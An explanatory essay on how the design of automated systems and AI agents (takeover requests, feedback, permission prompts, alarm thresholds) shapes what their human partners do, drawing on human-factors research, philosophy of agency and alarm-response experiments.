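# How the design of AI agents shapes what their human partners do

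## People and machines in a joint task

People now share many tasks with partly automatic machines. Pilots fly with autopilots, operators run chemical plants through control computers, drivers sit in cars that steer themselves on motorways, and programmers work with AI systems that write and run code. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have long studied how such machines affect the people who use them. Much of the effect depends on what the machine is designed to show the person, when it shows it, and how control passes between the two.

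The timing of an automated car's request for its driver to take over can affect how she responds. For example, a driver might be reading a message on the dashboard screen while her car steers and keeps its distance at 110 kilometres an hour on a motorway. Roadworks that the software cannot handle block her lane ahead, so the car sounds a chime and displays a line of text telling her to take the wheel. If the chime comes ten seconds before the car reaches the cones, she has about 300 metres, probably enough to look up, find the cones, check her mirror and change lanes. If it comes three seconds before, she has about 90 metres and is more likely to brake hard in her own lane without knowing what is behind her. If it comes two minutes before, there is nothing to see yet, and she may finish her message first.

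The form of the request also changes what the driver does. She could miss a small, silent amber icon until the car begins to slow. If the message is "lane closed ahead", she looks at the road and the mirror, but if it is "take over", she has to find out why. The example is invented, and only measurement can show how long real drivers take to resume control. But the driver's skill and intentions are the same throughout, so the differences in her behaviour come from choices the car's designers made before she got in.

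### The terms

Driving that car is a joint task, meaning its result depends on what both a person and a machine do. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) distinguish hard dependencies, where one party cannot do the job without the other, from soft ones, where help only makes the work quicker or safer. A robot that can lift 50 pounds has a hard dependency on its human partner when the load weighs 60. An able driver has a soft dependency on a car that warns of ice.

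A person and an AI system working on a joint task make up a human-AI team. Shneiderman argued in 2021 that the word "team" promises users more than designers can deliver. He preferred names such as "supertools" or "active appliances", which make it clear that the machine serves a person who stays in control. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research survey written with military operations in mind, kept the word. Its committee reasoned that an AI system, unlike a soldier's map or helmet, may have a role of its own to coordinate with the soldier's, and that being on a team doesn't imply equality in agency, responsibility or authority. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it does little to address Shneiderman's concern about what users come to expect. Some definitions are also more demanding, such as the one in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), which includes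 shared goals and continuing negotiation between the people and the machines. It is safer to use the term without assuming that the system has intentions or moral standing.

The word "agent" should be used with the same restraint. In its thin sense, a machine is an agent if it chooses actions towards a goal without being told each step. An autopilot qualifies because the crew sets a heading and an altitude and the autopilot works out how to move the controls. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) adopts a slightly fuller "weak notion of agency", which adds some ability to communicate. People bring far more than this to a shared task. Cila illustrates the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human collaboration with two flatmates cleaning their living room. Each intends that they clean it together, fits his plan to the other's, and is ready to help.

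Design means the choices made before anyone uses the machine that determine what it does, what it shows, what input it requests and what it hands over to the person. For the motorway car, these include the distance at which the chime sounds and what the car does if the driver doesn't respond. A signal is anything the machine presents that gives the person information about the situation or the machine itself. Silence is also a signal when the person would expect a warning. A driver who has heard the chime at every earlier set of roadworks will take silence to mean that the road is clear.

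A handover is the passing of control between a person and a machine, in either direction, and a takeover request is a machine's signal that the person must resume control. Designers choose who can start a handover. The National Academies distinguish adaptive automation, where the system changes its share of the work, from adaptable automation, where the person changes it. Some US Air Force fighter aircraft have an adaptive system that takes over the flight controls when it detects an imminent collision with the ground. An adaptable system lets people prepare for the change, but gives them one more thing to do when they may already be too busy.

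### Three working arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the machine warns and the person acts. A smoke detector does not put out a fire, and a cockpit alarm leaves the flying to the crew. The machine helps only through the person's response, so its rates of false alarms and missed dangers matter a great deal.

In other joint tasks, the machine acts and the person supervises. Engineers call this supervisory control. The person sets the goals, monitors operations, and steps in when something is abnormal. The driver reading her message nominally had this role. Woods described in *Cognitive Technologies* how supervision changes the work, from the trained perception and movement of manual control to monitoring, planning and managing faults.

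The machine may also act on its own but ask permission before certain steps. An AI agent that reorganises a company's files might move documents freely but stop and wait for approval before deleting any. Its designers must decide what happens if nobody replies. Johnson and colleagues describe a robot from Fong's 2001 work that asked a person questions such as "Can I drive through?" and made the decision itself if no answer came in time. A robot with the opposite default would have waited until someone answered, so the outcome when a person steps away from the screen depends on which default the designers chose.

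One machine can combine all of these arrangements. The motorway car may warn of a vehicle in the blind spot while the driver steers, keep the lane while she watches, and ask her to confirm before it overtakes. Her likely mistakes change with the arrangement. She can ignore a correct warning, notice too late that the steering has gone wrong, or confirm an overtake without looking.

### From the ironies of automation to joint activity

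Early concern about the supervisor's position came from the process industries, where computers were taking over the running of plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant could increase its problems with human operators rather than solve them. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, define "irony" in this sense as a solution that increases the problem. Bainbridge pointed out that a designer who regards operators as unreliable and tries to do without them still leaves them the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of duties, often with little support.

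One of the operator's duties is to take over when the automatic system fails, which requires manual skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge wrote that after a long spell of only monitoring, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. A takeover also usually means that something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take control, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once doesn't have that time and must decide on minimal information.

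Watching is no easier, because people cannot keep effective attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The plant therefore needs alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Requiring the operator to keep a log is a weak remedy, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions one by one if it was installed because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can. Bainbridge's final irony is that the automatic systems that work best may need the greatest investment in operator training, because they give operators the least practice.

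She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible, but did not conclude that plants should return to manual control. She wanted a reliable automatic response for failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said they should not build the plant. Her short paper argues mainly from the logic of the operator's situation, with scattered studies in support. It is useful for predicting where trouble will arise but gives little indication of how much to expect.

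Bainbridge also remarked that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting for its effects until it no longer can. Norman (1989) made this the central point of *The "Problem" of Automation*, a paper for a Royal Society meeting, published in 1990. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it reached its limit, and by then the crew had too little time to find the cause. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. In another incident, a jet was losing fuel from one wing while its autopilot kept it level. That crew found the leak because the second officer noticed an odd gauge reading and mentioned it to the captain.

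Norman imagines a captain handing the controls to the autopilot or to the first officer. Either way, the flying is automatic from the captain's point of view. If a fault started to pull the plane to one side, the first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more, whereas the autopilot would make the same corrections without any message. Norman concluded that the problem was the lack of feedback, not automation itself. He supported this with a 1979 crash on Cape Cod in which automation played no part. The captain had become incapacitated during the approach, possibly by a fatal heart attack, but he so rarely answered his first officer's calls that his silence raised no alarm.

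Designers understandably leave out feedback because the equipment works without it. A designer asked to keep an aircraft level has finished once it stays level. Norman admitted that good feedback was hard to supply. In both autopilot incidents the control wheel was turning in plain view, but this was too subtle a cue. Giving every instrument its own alarm only adds more buzzers, and constant commentary from a machine is like having a back-seat driver. He thought the automation of his day was at an awkward middle level. It could take over routine work but could not handle every abnormality or keep people informed, so he thought it should become either simpler or more capable.

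Norman's paper does not replace Bainbridge's, because he accepted the usual list of difficulties with automation, though he drew the opposite conclusion from it. Better feedback would help an operator whose understanding of the plant is out of date. It would do little for an operator whose manual skills are out of practice, so that part of her argument holds however good the display is. Norman also imagined a talkative first officer, whereas the captain on Cape Cod, though human, told his colleague no more than an autopilot would have. Norman later extended his argument to automated cars that require a driver to be ready to take over. He thought this requirement sounded sensible but was not, because people who supervise a system that nearly always works come to expect it to work.

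If the trouble lies in how the machine and the person interact, designers need to know what a good partner would provide. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that a machine should be designed from the beginning so that users can see what it is doing and will do next, and can redirect it when they see a need. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, started from how people coordinate with one another. They argued that people in a joint activity agree, often tacitly, to work together, can predict and direct one another, and maintain common ground, which is the knowledge and assumptions they share. The agreement includes a duty to signal before dropping out. Klein and colleagues doubted that any machine foreseeable at the time could enter fully into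 such an agreement.

Johnson and colleagues later set out three requirements that designers can apply without settling that doubt. A machine is observable if the person can see the relevant parts of its state and of what it registers about the task. The motorway car would be observable in this respect if its display showed that the software had lost the lane markings. A machine is predictable if it acts regularly enough for the person to plan her own actions around it, as when the request for control always comes at the same distance from roadworks. It is directable if she can change what it does, for example by cancelling a manoeuvre or taking back the wheel.

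These requirements can conflict with one another and with other aims. Klein and colleagues pointed out that a machine that adapts to its user may become harder to predict. More information is not always better, and Johnson and colleagues ask only for as much of each property as the shared work needs.

Johnson and colleagues also intend all three to run in both directions. They define directing a partner to include explicit commands, suggestions, warnings, and any prominent information that the sender expects to alter behaviour. By that definition, the chime in the car directs the driver just as her hands on the wheel direct the car, and the people who chose the chime's timing and wording influenced whether she braked or changed lanes.

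## The argument that machine design shapes human action

The motorway driver's case is one instance of a general argument about joint tasks, which runs as follows:

1. In a joint task, the person's part consists largely of responses to what the machine does and shows.
2. Design fixes what the machine does and shows.
3. People adjust over time to the machine's record.
4. So the same person in the same situation will act differently under different designs.
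5. So nobody can fully explain or fairly judge the person's conduct without reference to the design.

Statements 1 to 3 are premises, and 4 follows from them once its wording is exact. Statement 5 needs a further premise.

The word "largely" in premise 1 covers a wide range. Nearly everything the supervisor of a chemical plant does is a response to the machine. A programmer working with an AI agent begins by telling it what to build, then responds to its questions and code. The premise also requires that responses vary with what the machine presents. If a user approves every request without reading it, the wording of the next request won't affect what she does, although the number of earlier requests may explain her habit.

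Premise 2 is literally true of a smoke detector but less obviously true of a machine that learns, because its developers do not choose each output. Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* discusses software that uses machine learning to monitor a user's mental health. If the evidence is ambiguous, the software may overestimate the user's risk of self-harm and advise her accordingly. The designers did not write that advice for her, but they set the goal of getting people to seek help and decided how the software should behave under uncertainty. The design of such software fixes its tendencies and limits rather than its individual outputs, which is enough for the argument because statement 4 is also about tendencies.

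Premise 3 is a claim about learning, and researchers have tested it with alarms and other signals. A machine's record is the person's experience of how often it was right, when it gave a warning and when it stayed silent. Norman's supervisors adjust to a machine's record when they come to expect a nearly reliable system to work.

### Changing only the design

Statement 4 has to compare probabilities, because people do not do the same thing every time. The same driver might change lanes after a chime on Monday and brake after an identical chime on Tuesday. Let P(a | h, s, d) be the probability that person h takes action a in situation s with a machine of design d. Statement 4 then means that for some designs d and d′, and some action a,

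P(a | h, s, d) ≠ P(a | h, s, d′).

Suppose that a chime ten seconds before the roadworks gives the driver a 70 per cent chance of changing lanes, a 20 per cent chance of braking in her own lane and a 10 per cent chance of doing nothing in time. With a chime three seconds before, the chances are 20, 60 and 20 per cent. The total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, is half the sum of the absolute differences, or (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. It ranges from 0, when both designs give the same chances, to 1, when no action is possible under both.

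On this reading, statement 4 is fairly modest. Many design changes, such as a new colour for the dashboard trim, probably have a distance close to zero. Only experiments can show which changes matter and by how much.

The test also depends on how we define the situation and the person. The situation is everything outside the person and the machine, such as the position of the cones, the traffic and the weather. The number of seconds between the chime and the cones is part of the design.

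Holding the person fixed is harder, because premise 3 implies that the design changes her. One option is to fix the driver as she is when the chime sounds, with her memories of earlier chimes, and vary only today's signal. This measures the effect of the signal. Another is to fix her as she was on the day she bought the car and compare what she would do after a year with each design. This measures the effect of living with a design, including what she learns from it. The two tests can give opposite results. A very sensitive warning system might make her brake more often in the first week but less often after a year of false warnings.

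Nobody can run either test perfectly on one person, since a driver cannot meet the same roadworks for the first time twice, so experimenters usually assign people to designs at random and compare the groups. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the design changed the probabilities for at least some people. But similar averages don't show that the design had no effect, because it could have made half the drivers more likely to brake and the other half less likely. A group result also doesn't show how much the design affected a particular driver, which is often what a court or an employer wants to know.

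### Information, expectation and opportunity

An AI agent's design affects what people do through what they are told, what they have learned to expect, and the time and means they have left to act. Each can change without the others. For example, when an office worker's agent stops and asks for permission to delete some files, the worker's response may depend on all three.

Changing the information would mean changing the request itself, which might read "Run clean-up?" or might list the 412 files and mark those without a backup. The worker has the same experience with the agent and the same time to answer in both cases, but only the list would let her notice a contract she still needs.

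An experimenter can vary a user's expectations by keeping today's request identical and changing the history. In one version, the agent has made 200 requests this month, all harmless. In the other, it has made three, and she found a mistake in two of them. She is likely to read today's request more carefully in the second version.

Opportunity is what she can still do once she has understood the request. The agent might wait until she answers, or go ahead after 30 seconds. It might let her open the files before she answers and restore them later, or offer only "yes" and "no". Sometimes the design leaves the person no opportunity. Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that driverless vehicles must make split-second decisions with no time to consult a human controller, and that this autonomy reduces human control.

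An improvement in one of these respects can make another worse. An earlier chime gives the driver more time, but the car's software must judge the road from further away and will probably give more false warnings, which weaken her response to later ones. A more detailed deletion request takes longer to read, and a worker who gets many of them may stop reading them. A designer therefore cannot assume that a change that helps in a single trial will still help after months of use.

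### From different conduct to fair judgement

Statement 5 contains a claim about explanation and a claim about judgement. The claim about explanation needs little support beyond statement 4. If someone asks why the driver braked instead of changing lanes, and an earlier chime would probably have led her to change lanes, then an account that leaves out the chime is incomplete, though not necessarily false. Popa borrows an example from the philosopher R. G. Collingwood in which a highway engineer attributes an accident to the poor condition of the road and a police officer attributes it to a reckless driver. Both can be right, just as the timing of the chime and the driver's inattention can both help explain one crash.

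The claim about judgement does not follow from statement 4, because many things make an act more or less likely without affecting how anyone should judge it. An unlocked door makes a burglary more likely, but the burglar is no less to blame. Someone could therefore accept that design changes what people do and still think the design is irrelevant to how we judge them.

The argument needs another premise, about fairness. One such premise is that a fair judgement of someone's conduct takes account of what she could know and do at the time, and of what she had good reason to expect. The claim about judgement then follows for joint tasks in which design affected any of those things. The unlocked door does not meet this condition, because the burglar was just as able to know that he was stealing, and to walk past, as he would have been if the door had been locked.

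The added premise is moral, and no experiment could establish it. Most people accept something like it when they excuse a mistake that nobody could have avoided. Someone who thinks the person at the controls should answer for the result, whatever she knew, will reject the premise without needing to dispute any finding about human behaviour. The part about expectation is the most open to dispute. A driver who has heard the chime at every earlier set of roadworks has some reason to rely on it, but a critic could answer that the manual included an instruction not to.

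Statement 5 also leaves open whether the design will make the human's conduct look better or worse. If the car gave the driver a clear message and ten seconds to act, and she went on reading, her conduct looks worse. An investigator has to examine the design to find that out.

### Determinism, nudging and manipulation

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must follow. Statement 4 is much narrower. It allows that designers could have chosen a different chime, and that the driver has some chance of doing each of several things under either design. It does not imply anything about whether automated cars will spread or how they will affect cities.

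Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use "nudge" to mean predictably steering people towards an option without removing the others or making them much harder or more expensive to choose. A shop nudges its customers by putting fruit at eye level. Some machine designs also nudge people, for instance by highlighting the "approve" button. But design can also shape actions that nobody meant to influence, and it can take options away. A late chime is more than a nudge because, with three seconds left, the driver may have no safe way to change lanes.

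Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but most accounts involve influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits a weakness in it. A truthful, early warning also changes what someone does, but by giving her a reason to act and time to think. Evidence that a design changed a person's conduct therefore does not by itself show that the design manipulated her. Showing manipulation would also require knowing how the influence worked and, on many accounts, what the designers intended.

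### Ordinary tools, skilled users and mutual dependence

Every tool shapes its user. For example, a carpenter swings a heavy hammer differently from a light one. A critic might object that machines are therefore nothing special, and that nobody builds a theory of responsibility on that effect. This doesn't weaken the argument, because responsibility can depend on simple tools too. If the head of a hammer flies off and injures someone, a fair judge will want to know about the hammer as well as the carpenter.

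Premise 1 does apply less to hammers than to automated cars. The carpenter decides when and where to strike, and the hammer does nothing in between. In *Interacting with Machines*, Schmidt and Loidolt (2023) broadly define an agent as a "locus of control", something that takes over control of part of a situation. A hammer has no such control, but an electric toy car programmed to steer in certain ways in certain circumstances has a little. The more of a situation a machine controls, the more of what the person does is a reaction to the machine.

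Popa adds that people can tell what a hammer is for from its shape, while the causal chain behind a learning system's behaviour is longer and not fully intelligible. Users cannot tell what the system will do by looking at it, so they have to rely on its signals and past behaviour. An AI agent differs from a hammer in degree, but the difference is large enough to make the agent's design worth studying separately.

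Another reply is that a skilled operator can compensate for a bad design, which is often true. A pilot who knows that an alarm is unreliable may check a second instrument before she acts, and the flight may go as well as it would have with a better alarm. But the unreliable alarm has changed what she does, so the example supports statement 4. Two designs can lead to the same outcome while requiring different amounts of work from the person.

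The machine's design also limits how skilled an operator can become and what that skill can achieve. Skill cannot give an operator information that the machine has not displayed, and Bainbridge had already pointed out that an operator who only monitors gets little practice. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby note that people can react too slowly to intervene effectively and have a limited ability to predict what artificial systems will do. They mention both as possible grounds for giving the human partner a smaller share of responsibility.

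The reply about skill is partly right, because the effect of a design differs from person to person and may be close to zero for a very experienced operator. An investigator who knows that most drivers fail with a three-second warning still doesn't know that a particular driver would have succeeded with ten. Experience can also change what others may fairly ask of someone. Airlines, for example, expect more of a captain than of a passenger who has to take the controls.

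A third difficulty is that human behavior also shapes machine design, so it would be one-sided to describe only how machines shape people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes systems in which human and technical components "mutually affect each other". Designers study how people behave and build around what they expect. If they think drivers will ignore a quiet chime, they fit a louder one. Drivers then get used to the louder chime, and the next model may vibrate the seat.

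Over the years, machine design and human action shape each other, but during a single drive the influence runs from design to action. Engineers designed the chime before the driver set out, and nothing she does in the ten seconds after it sounds can change when it sounded. Some machines adapt to their users during use. For these, the relevant design is the rule by which the machine adapts, and the test compares one rule with another.

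Design and human behaviour influence each other, which makes evidence about their effects harder to interpret. Suppose a manufacturer fits earlier warnings in the models that older people tend to buy. If drivers of those models react more slowly on average, someone comparing accident records could conclude that early warnings make people slow, even if the cause was age. An experiment avoids this problem by giving different designs to similar people. The mutual influence also affects how responsibility is judged. Designers who built around a predictable human habit cannot easily claim that its consequences surprised them, and a user who chose some of the settings, for example by switching off approval requests, has contributed to the design she later works under.

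### Whether the machine has to be an agent

A more philosophical critic objects to the vocabulary, arguing that a machine is not an agent, so nobody can act jointly with one and there is no human-AI team to study. Part of the difficulty is that philosophers have usually modeled agency on human intentional action, which, as the philosopher Pacherie points out, makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency.

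Strasser and Wilby reject two demanding standards for taking part in joint action. Donald Davidson held that intentional action requires a whole network of beliefs. In his view, a person cannot intend to pour a cup of coffee without believing that coffee is a liquid, that one can pour liquids, and much else. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and animals seem to take part in joint activities without such a network, and argue that full agency develops gradually. John Searle held that intentions and consciousness are biological phenomena, like digestion. Strasser and Wilby suggest that living bodies may be only one way of meeting the conditions for agency. These arguments weaken two reasons for excluding machines from joint action, but they do not show that any machine meets a less demanding standard.

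Anna Strasser has also tried to define that standard. *From tools to social agents* (2020) argues that joint actions can be asymmetric, meaning that the participants need not have the same abilities. For example, an adult and a small child can do something together even if only the adult fully understands it. In her 2024 talk, *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, she divided asymmetric minimal joint action into minimal agency and minimal coordination. Coordination requires some ability to anticipate what the other participant will do next, an exchange of social information, and a minimal sense of commitment, which can be just an expectation about the partner or a motivation to do one's part. In the most minimal case, only the human has this sense of commitment.

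In a 2021 paper, Strasser counts a machine as a social interaction partner if it uses socio-cognitive abilities to contribute to a reciprocal exchange of social information. A robot that follows a person's gaze before handing her a cup might pass this test, but a smoke detector would not. The account's weak point is that the commitment is one-sided. If the person expects the robot to hand her the cup and the robot expects nothing of her, it's unclear what makes the action joint apart from how she regards it.

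Strasser and Wilby admit that no existing machine clearly intends an end, although it may be very good at choosing means. They think true collaboration requires both partners to intend the end. In their example, two people making hollandaise sauce are not truly collaborating, because one is doing it at gunpoint. Strasser and Wilby therefore propose an "AI-stance", in which the human partner treats the machine as fully rational about means within its domain and as having nothing to contribute about ends. They think this would allow people to assign machines some moral responsibility within a limited domain. But they also accept that blaming a machine seems senseless and that nobody knows how to punish one. They leave it to future research whether something like liability insurance could serve instead, so it remains unclear what the machine's share of responsibility would consist of.

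Schmidt and Loidolt sort the cases by whether the person and the machine share a goal and whether people have fully anticipated what the machine may do. In coordination, the two do not share a goal. For example, a virus scanner that pauses when the user needs the computer's memory takes account of her activity but is not working on her document. In collaboration, they share a goal that people have set, and the machine stays within possibilities that people have foreseen and programmed. In cooperation, they also share a goal set by people, but the machine can find solutions that nobody anticipated.

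The paper illustrates cooperation with an imaginary solar-powered rover on an unknown planet. The rover keeps taking winding routes through the shade, and when the scientists on Earth try to steer it into the sun, it warns them that the sunny route is not optimal. They let it continue through the shade, and months later they discover energy fields on the sunlit ground that would have drained it.

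Schmidt and Loidolt reserve social partnership for conscious beings who can treat one another as more than means. They would also reserve the word "team" for such beings, because applying it to machines invites people to project human features on them. A human-AI team in the thin sense corresponds to what they call collaboration and cooperation. The disagreement is mostly about which word misleads people least, and it echoes Shneiderman's worry about what "team" leads people to expect.

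*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025), a philosophy paper, takes the most optimistic view, arguing that a person and a machine can together form one collective agent. Their goals must align, their abilities must complement each other, and their interaction must be stable, but they need not share consciousness. A doctor and a diagnostic system might qualify, with the doctor supplying ethical judgement and knowledge of the patient, and the system finding patterns in images and records. The paper also discusses the obvious worry that functional conditions like these may not distinguish real integration from ordinary tool use.

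For Popa, a system has minimal agency if it is distinct from its surroundings, does something by itself, and does so according to a goal or norm. Some AI systems qualify, and they may set their own sub-goals. But their goals come from the people who research, design and approve them, whereas an animal's goals, such as survival, have a biological basis. Popa therefore concludes that AI systems are not morally responsible, and that responsibility for a failure traces back to those people and institutions. In one example, a learning toy robot that runs around a flat to entertain a child collides with the child and injures them. The robot pursued its intended goal but broke a safety norm that its designers should have built in and tested.

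Chai and Railton agree that people mostly specify the goals of current AI agents from outside, but add that the idea of agency does not require this. Popa's claim is therefore safer as a description of present systems than as a claim about all artificial agents. People who set a goal also do not necessarily control every way it might be pursued. Popa accepts that people should not be blamed for what they could not fully control, so tracing the goal to its source identifies who may have to answer for a failure, but not how much blame each deserves.

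The main argument does not depend on any of these accounts. Its premises are about how a person responds, how a machine behaves and which choices determine that behaviour, and all of them can be true of a smoke detector. Schmidt and Loidolt's scientists left the rover alone after it displayed a warning. Without the warning they would probably have driven it into sunlight, whether it was a partner or a tool. Even if a doctor and a diagnostic system form one collective agent, a researcher can still replace the system and observe what the doctor does. Popa's view supports the argument most, because it connects a machine's behaviour to decisions that people made. If machines began to choose their own ends, premise 2 would be weaker, since their designers would determine less of what they do.

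Users' beliefs about a machine's agency affect what they expect from it. Schmidt and Loidolt describe how a human-like appearance can lead people to trust a machine as if it had goodwill towards them. An office worker who thinks of her AI agent as a colleague may assume that it would mention a problem without being asked, and so may check its work less often. Her assumption may be wrong, but it still changes what she does, and the designers helped produce it by giving the agent a name and a friendly manner.

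## Alarms and how people answer them

Alarms are a good test of the argument because an experimenter can change how often an alarm is right and count how often people answer it. Even a very good sensor can produce mostly false alarms, and some arithmetic showing why makes the results easier to follow.

### Hits, misses and the threshold

Suppose a sensor measures the gas around a pipe in a chemical plant and sounds an alarm when the reading passes a cut-off. A leak usually raises the reading, but readings also change with wind and temperature, so a small leak can give a lower reading than an intact pipe. The sensor will therefore sometimes miss a leak or sound a false alarm, wherever the designers set the cut-off.

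Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 book, sorts an alarm's results into four kinds. When the pipe is leaking, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. When the pipe is intact, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of leaks that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a leak that do.

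Both rates depend on the sensor's sensitivity, which is how well its readings separate danger from safety. In the simplest version of the theory, the readings for leaking and intact pipes form two bell curves of equal width, and sensitivity is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations. The rates also depend on the threshold, which is how much evidence the machine needs before it sounds the alarm. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms, so the designers need a more sensitive sensor to reduce both misses and false alarms.

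Designers usually set the alarm threshold low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm, as Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. That assumption is often correct, but it doesn't account for how the operator will respond to the extra false alarms.

An operator who hears the alarm wants to know how likely it is that the pipe is leaking now. This is the alarm's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true. Let H be the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, and b the base rate, meaning the share of all cases in which there is danger. Dangers with an alarm make up b × H of all cases, and safe cases with an alarm make up (1 − b) × F. The share of alarms that are true is therefore

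PPV = (b × H) / (b × H + (1 − b) × F).

Suppose the pipe is leaking in 2 per cent of the cases that the sensor checks. With a low threshold, the sensor has a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. With a high threshold, the rates are 76 per cent and 0.5 per cent. The sensitivity is the same, about 3.3 standard deviations, so the designers have changed only the threshold. In 10,000 cases, 200 of them leaks, the results are as follows:

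| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 190 | 152 |
| Misses | 10 | 48 |
| False alarms | 490 | 49 |
| Correct silences | 9,310 | 9,751 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 28% | 76% |
| Leaks caught if operators answer every alarm | 95% | 76% |
| Leaks caught if operators answer alarms in proportion to how often they are true | 27% | 57% |

Most alarms at the low threshold are false because safe cases far outnumber leaks. The sensor raises 490 false alarms (5 per cent of 9,800 safe cases) and 190 true ones (95 per cent of 200 leaks). If the same sensor monitored a pipe that leaked in 20 per cent of cases, 83 per cent of its alarms would be true at the same threshold.

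The last row of the table gives the results if operators answer 28 per cent of alarms when 28 per cent are true, and 76 per cent when 76 per cent are true. At the low threshold, they answer about 53 of the 190 true alarms, so the operator and sensor together catch 27 per cent of the leaks. At the high threshold, the sensor misses more leaks, but operators answer about 115 of the 152 true alarms, so together they catch 57 per cent.

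This simplified calculation assumes that the operator has no information besides the alarm. She cannot smell gas, read a second gauge or walk over to the pipe, so she is no more likely to answer a true alarm than a false one. If she could check every alarm quickly and accurately, the low threshold would be better, because she would catch 95 per cent of the leaks with it and 76 per cent with the high one.

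### When it is reasonable to ignore an alarm

An operator who ignores alarms may seem careless, but sometimes it is the better choice. Let L be the extra loss from ignoring a true alarm instead of answering it, and W the waste from answering a false alarm instead of ignoring it. The expected cost of ignoring an alarm is PPV × L, and the expected cost of answering it is (1 − PPV) × W. She should answer when

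PPV × L > (1 − PPV) × W.

Suppose answering an alarm means shutting down a production line. A needless shutdown costs €1,000, and ignoring a real leak costs €2,000 more than a prompt shutdown. At the low threshold, ignoring an alarm has an expected cost of about €560 and answering it about €720, so she should ignore every alarm. At the high threshold, ignoring an alarm has an expected cost of about €1,520 and answering it about €240, so she should answer every one. If a leak could cause an explosion costing a million euros, she should answer every alarm at either threshold.

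Under the rule, a person should answer either every alarm or none, because without other information every alarm looks the same. Answering alarms in proportion to their accuracy, which psychologists call probability matching, does worse. If 75 per cent of alarms are true, and answering a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a true one, someone who answers every alarm is right 75 per cent of the time, while someone who answers a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5 per cent of the time.

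The rule also doesn't specify whose losses to count. An operator may lose ten minutes by answering a false alarm, while the people downwind bear most of the harm from a leak, so ignoring the alarm could be reasonable for her but wrong for the plant.

### Crying wolf in the laboratory

The "cry wolf" effect is when people respond slowly or not at all to an alarm because it has often been false. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, because danger is rare. In their laboratory study, people answered promptly when at least 39 per cent of alarms were true, but much more slowly when only 25 per cent were.

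In a doctoral dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students alarms to deal with while they worked on another task. The alarms were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and about 10 per cent answered nearly all or nearly none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the other task also changed responses modestly. Most of the students therefore behaved as the last row of the table assumes.

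Matching was less common in four later experiments, with 256 participants in total, reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014). The experiments simulated the control room of a chemical plant. Participants worked out orders for chemicals while a container went through a quality check about every ten seconds. A red light meant that the container might be faulty, and participants had a few seconds to send it for reworking or let it pass. They earned two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so the rational policy was to answer every alarm if more than half were true and none if fewer than half were.

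The alarm always had an 80 per cent hit rate and a 40 per cent false-alarm rate. The experimenters changed how many containers were faulty, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of alarms were true, depending on the group. Because the sensor stayed the same, the experiments are direct evidence that people adjust to a machine's record, but only indirect evidence about what happens when a designer moves the alarm's threshold.

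In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. They practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer sounding after each wrong decision, and then saw the alarm's actual error figures. Where 70 or 90 per cent of alarms were true, 16 of 21 people answered almost all of them. Where half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 ignored more than 90 per cent of them, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered almost all.

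The average response rate in the less reliable conditions was close to the share of true alarms, but an average can suggest probability matching even when few people are matching. This one combined people who ignored almost every alarm with people who answered too often. When half the alarms were true, for example, people with a mixed strategy answered 66 per cent of them.

People can ignore an alarm without distrusting it. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, analysed what appears to be the same group of 56 students. Response rates rose with the students' estimates of how often the alarm was true (a correlation of 0.65), and trust ratings did not explain the link. Trust was lowest when half the alarms were true. Students trusted an alarm that was nearly always false somewhat more, presumably because they knew what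 to expect from it, but they ignored it and spent the time on their orders.

The second experiment added a button that let 80 new participants check a container before deciding. A check took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer, but participants couldn't work on the orders during a check. Even when 90 per cent of alarms were false, nobody ignored nearly all of them, and most people checked almost every one. This group made the most accurate decisions about alarms because they checked most often. They were right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the group whose alarms were true 90 per cent of the time.

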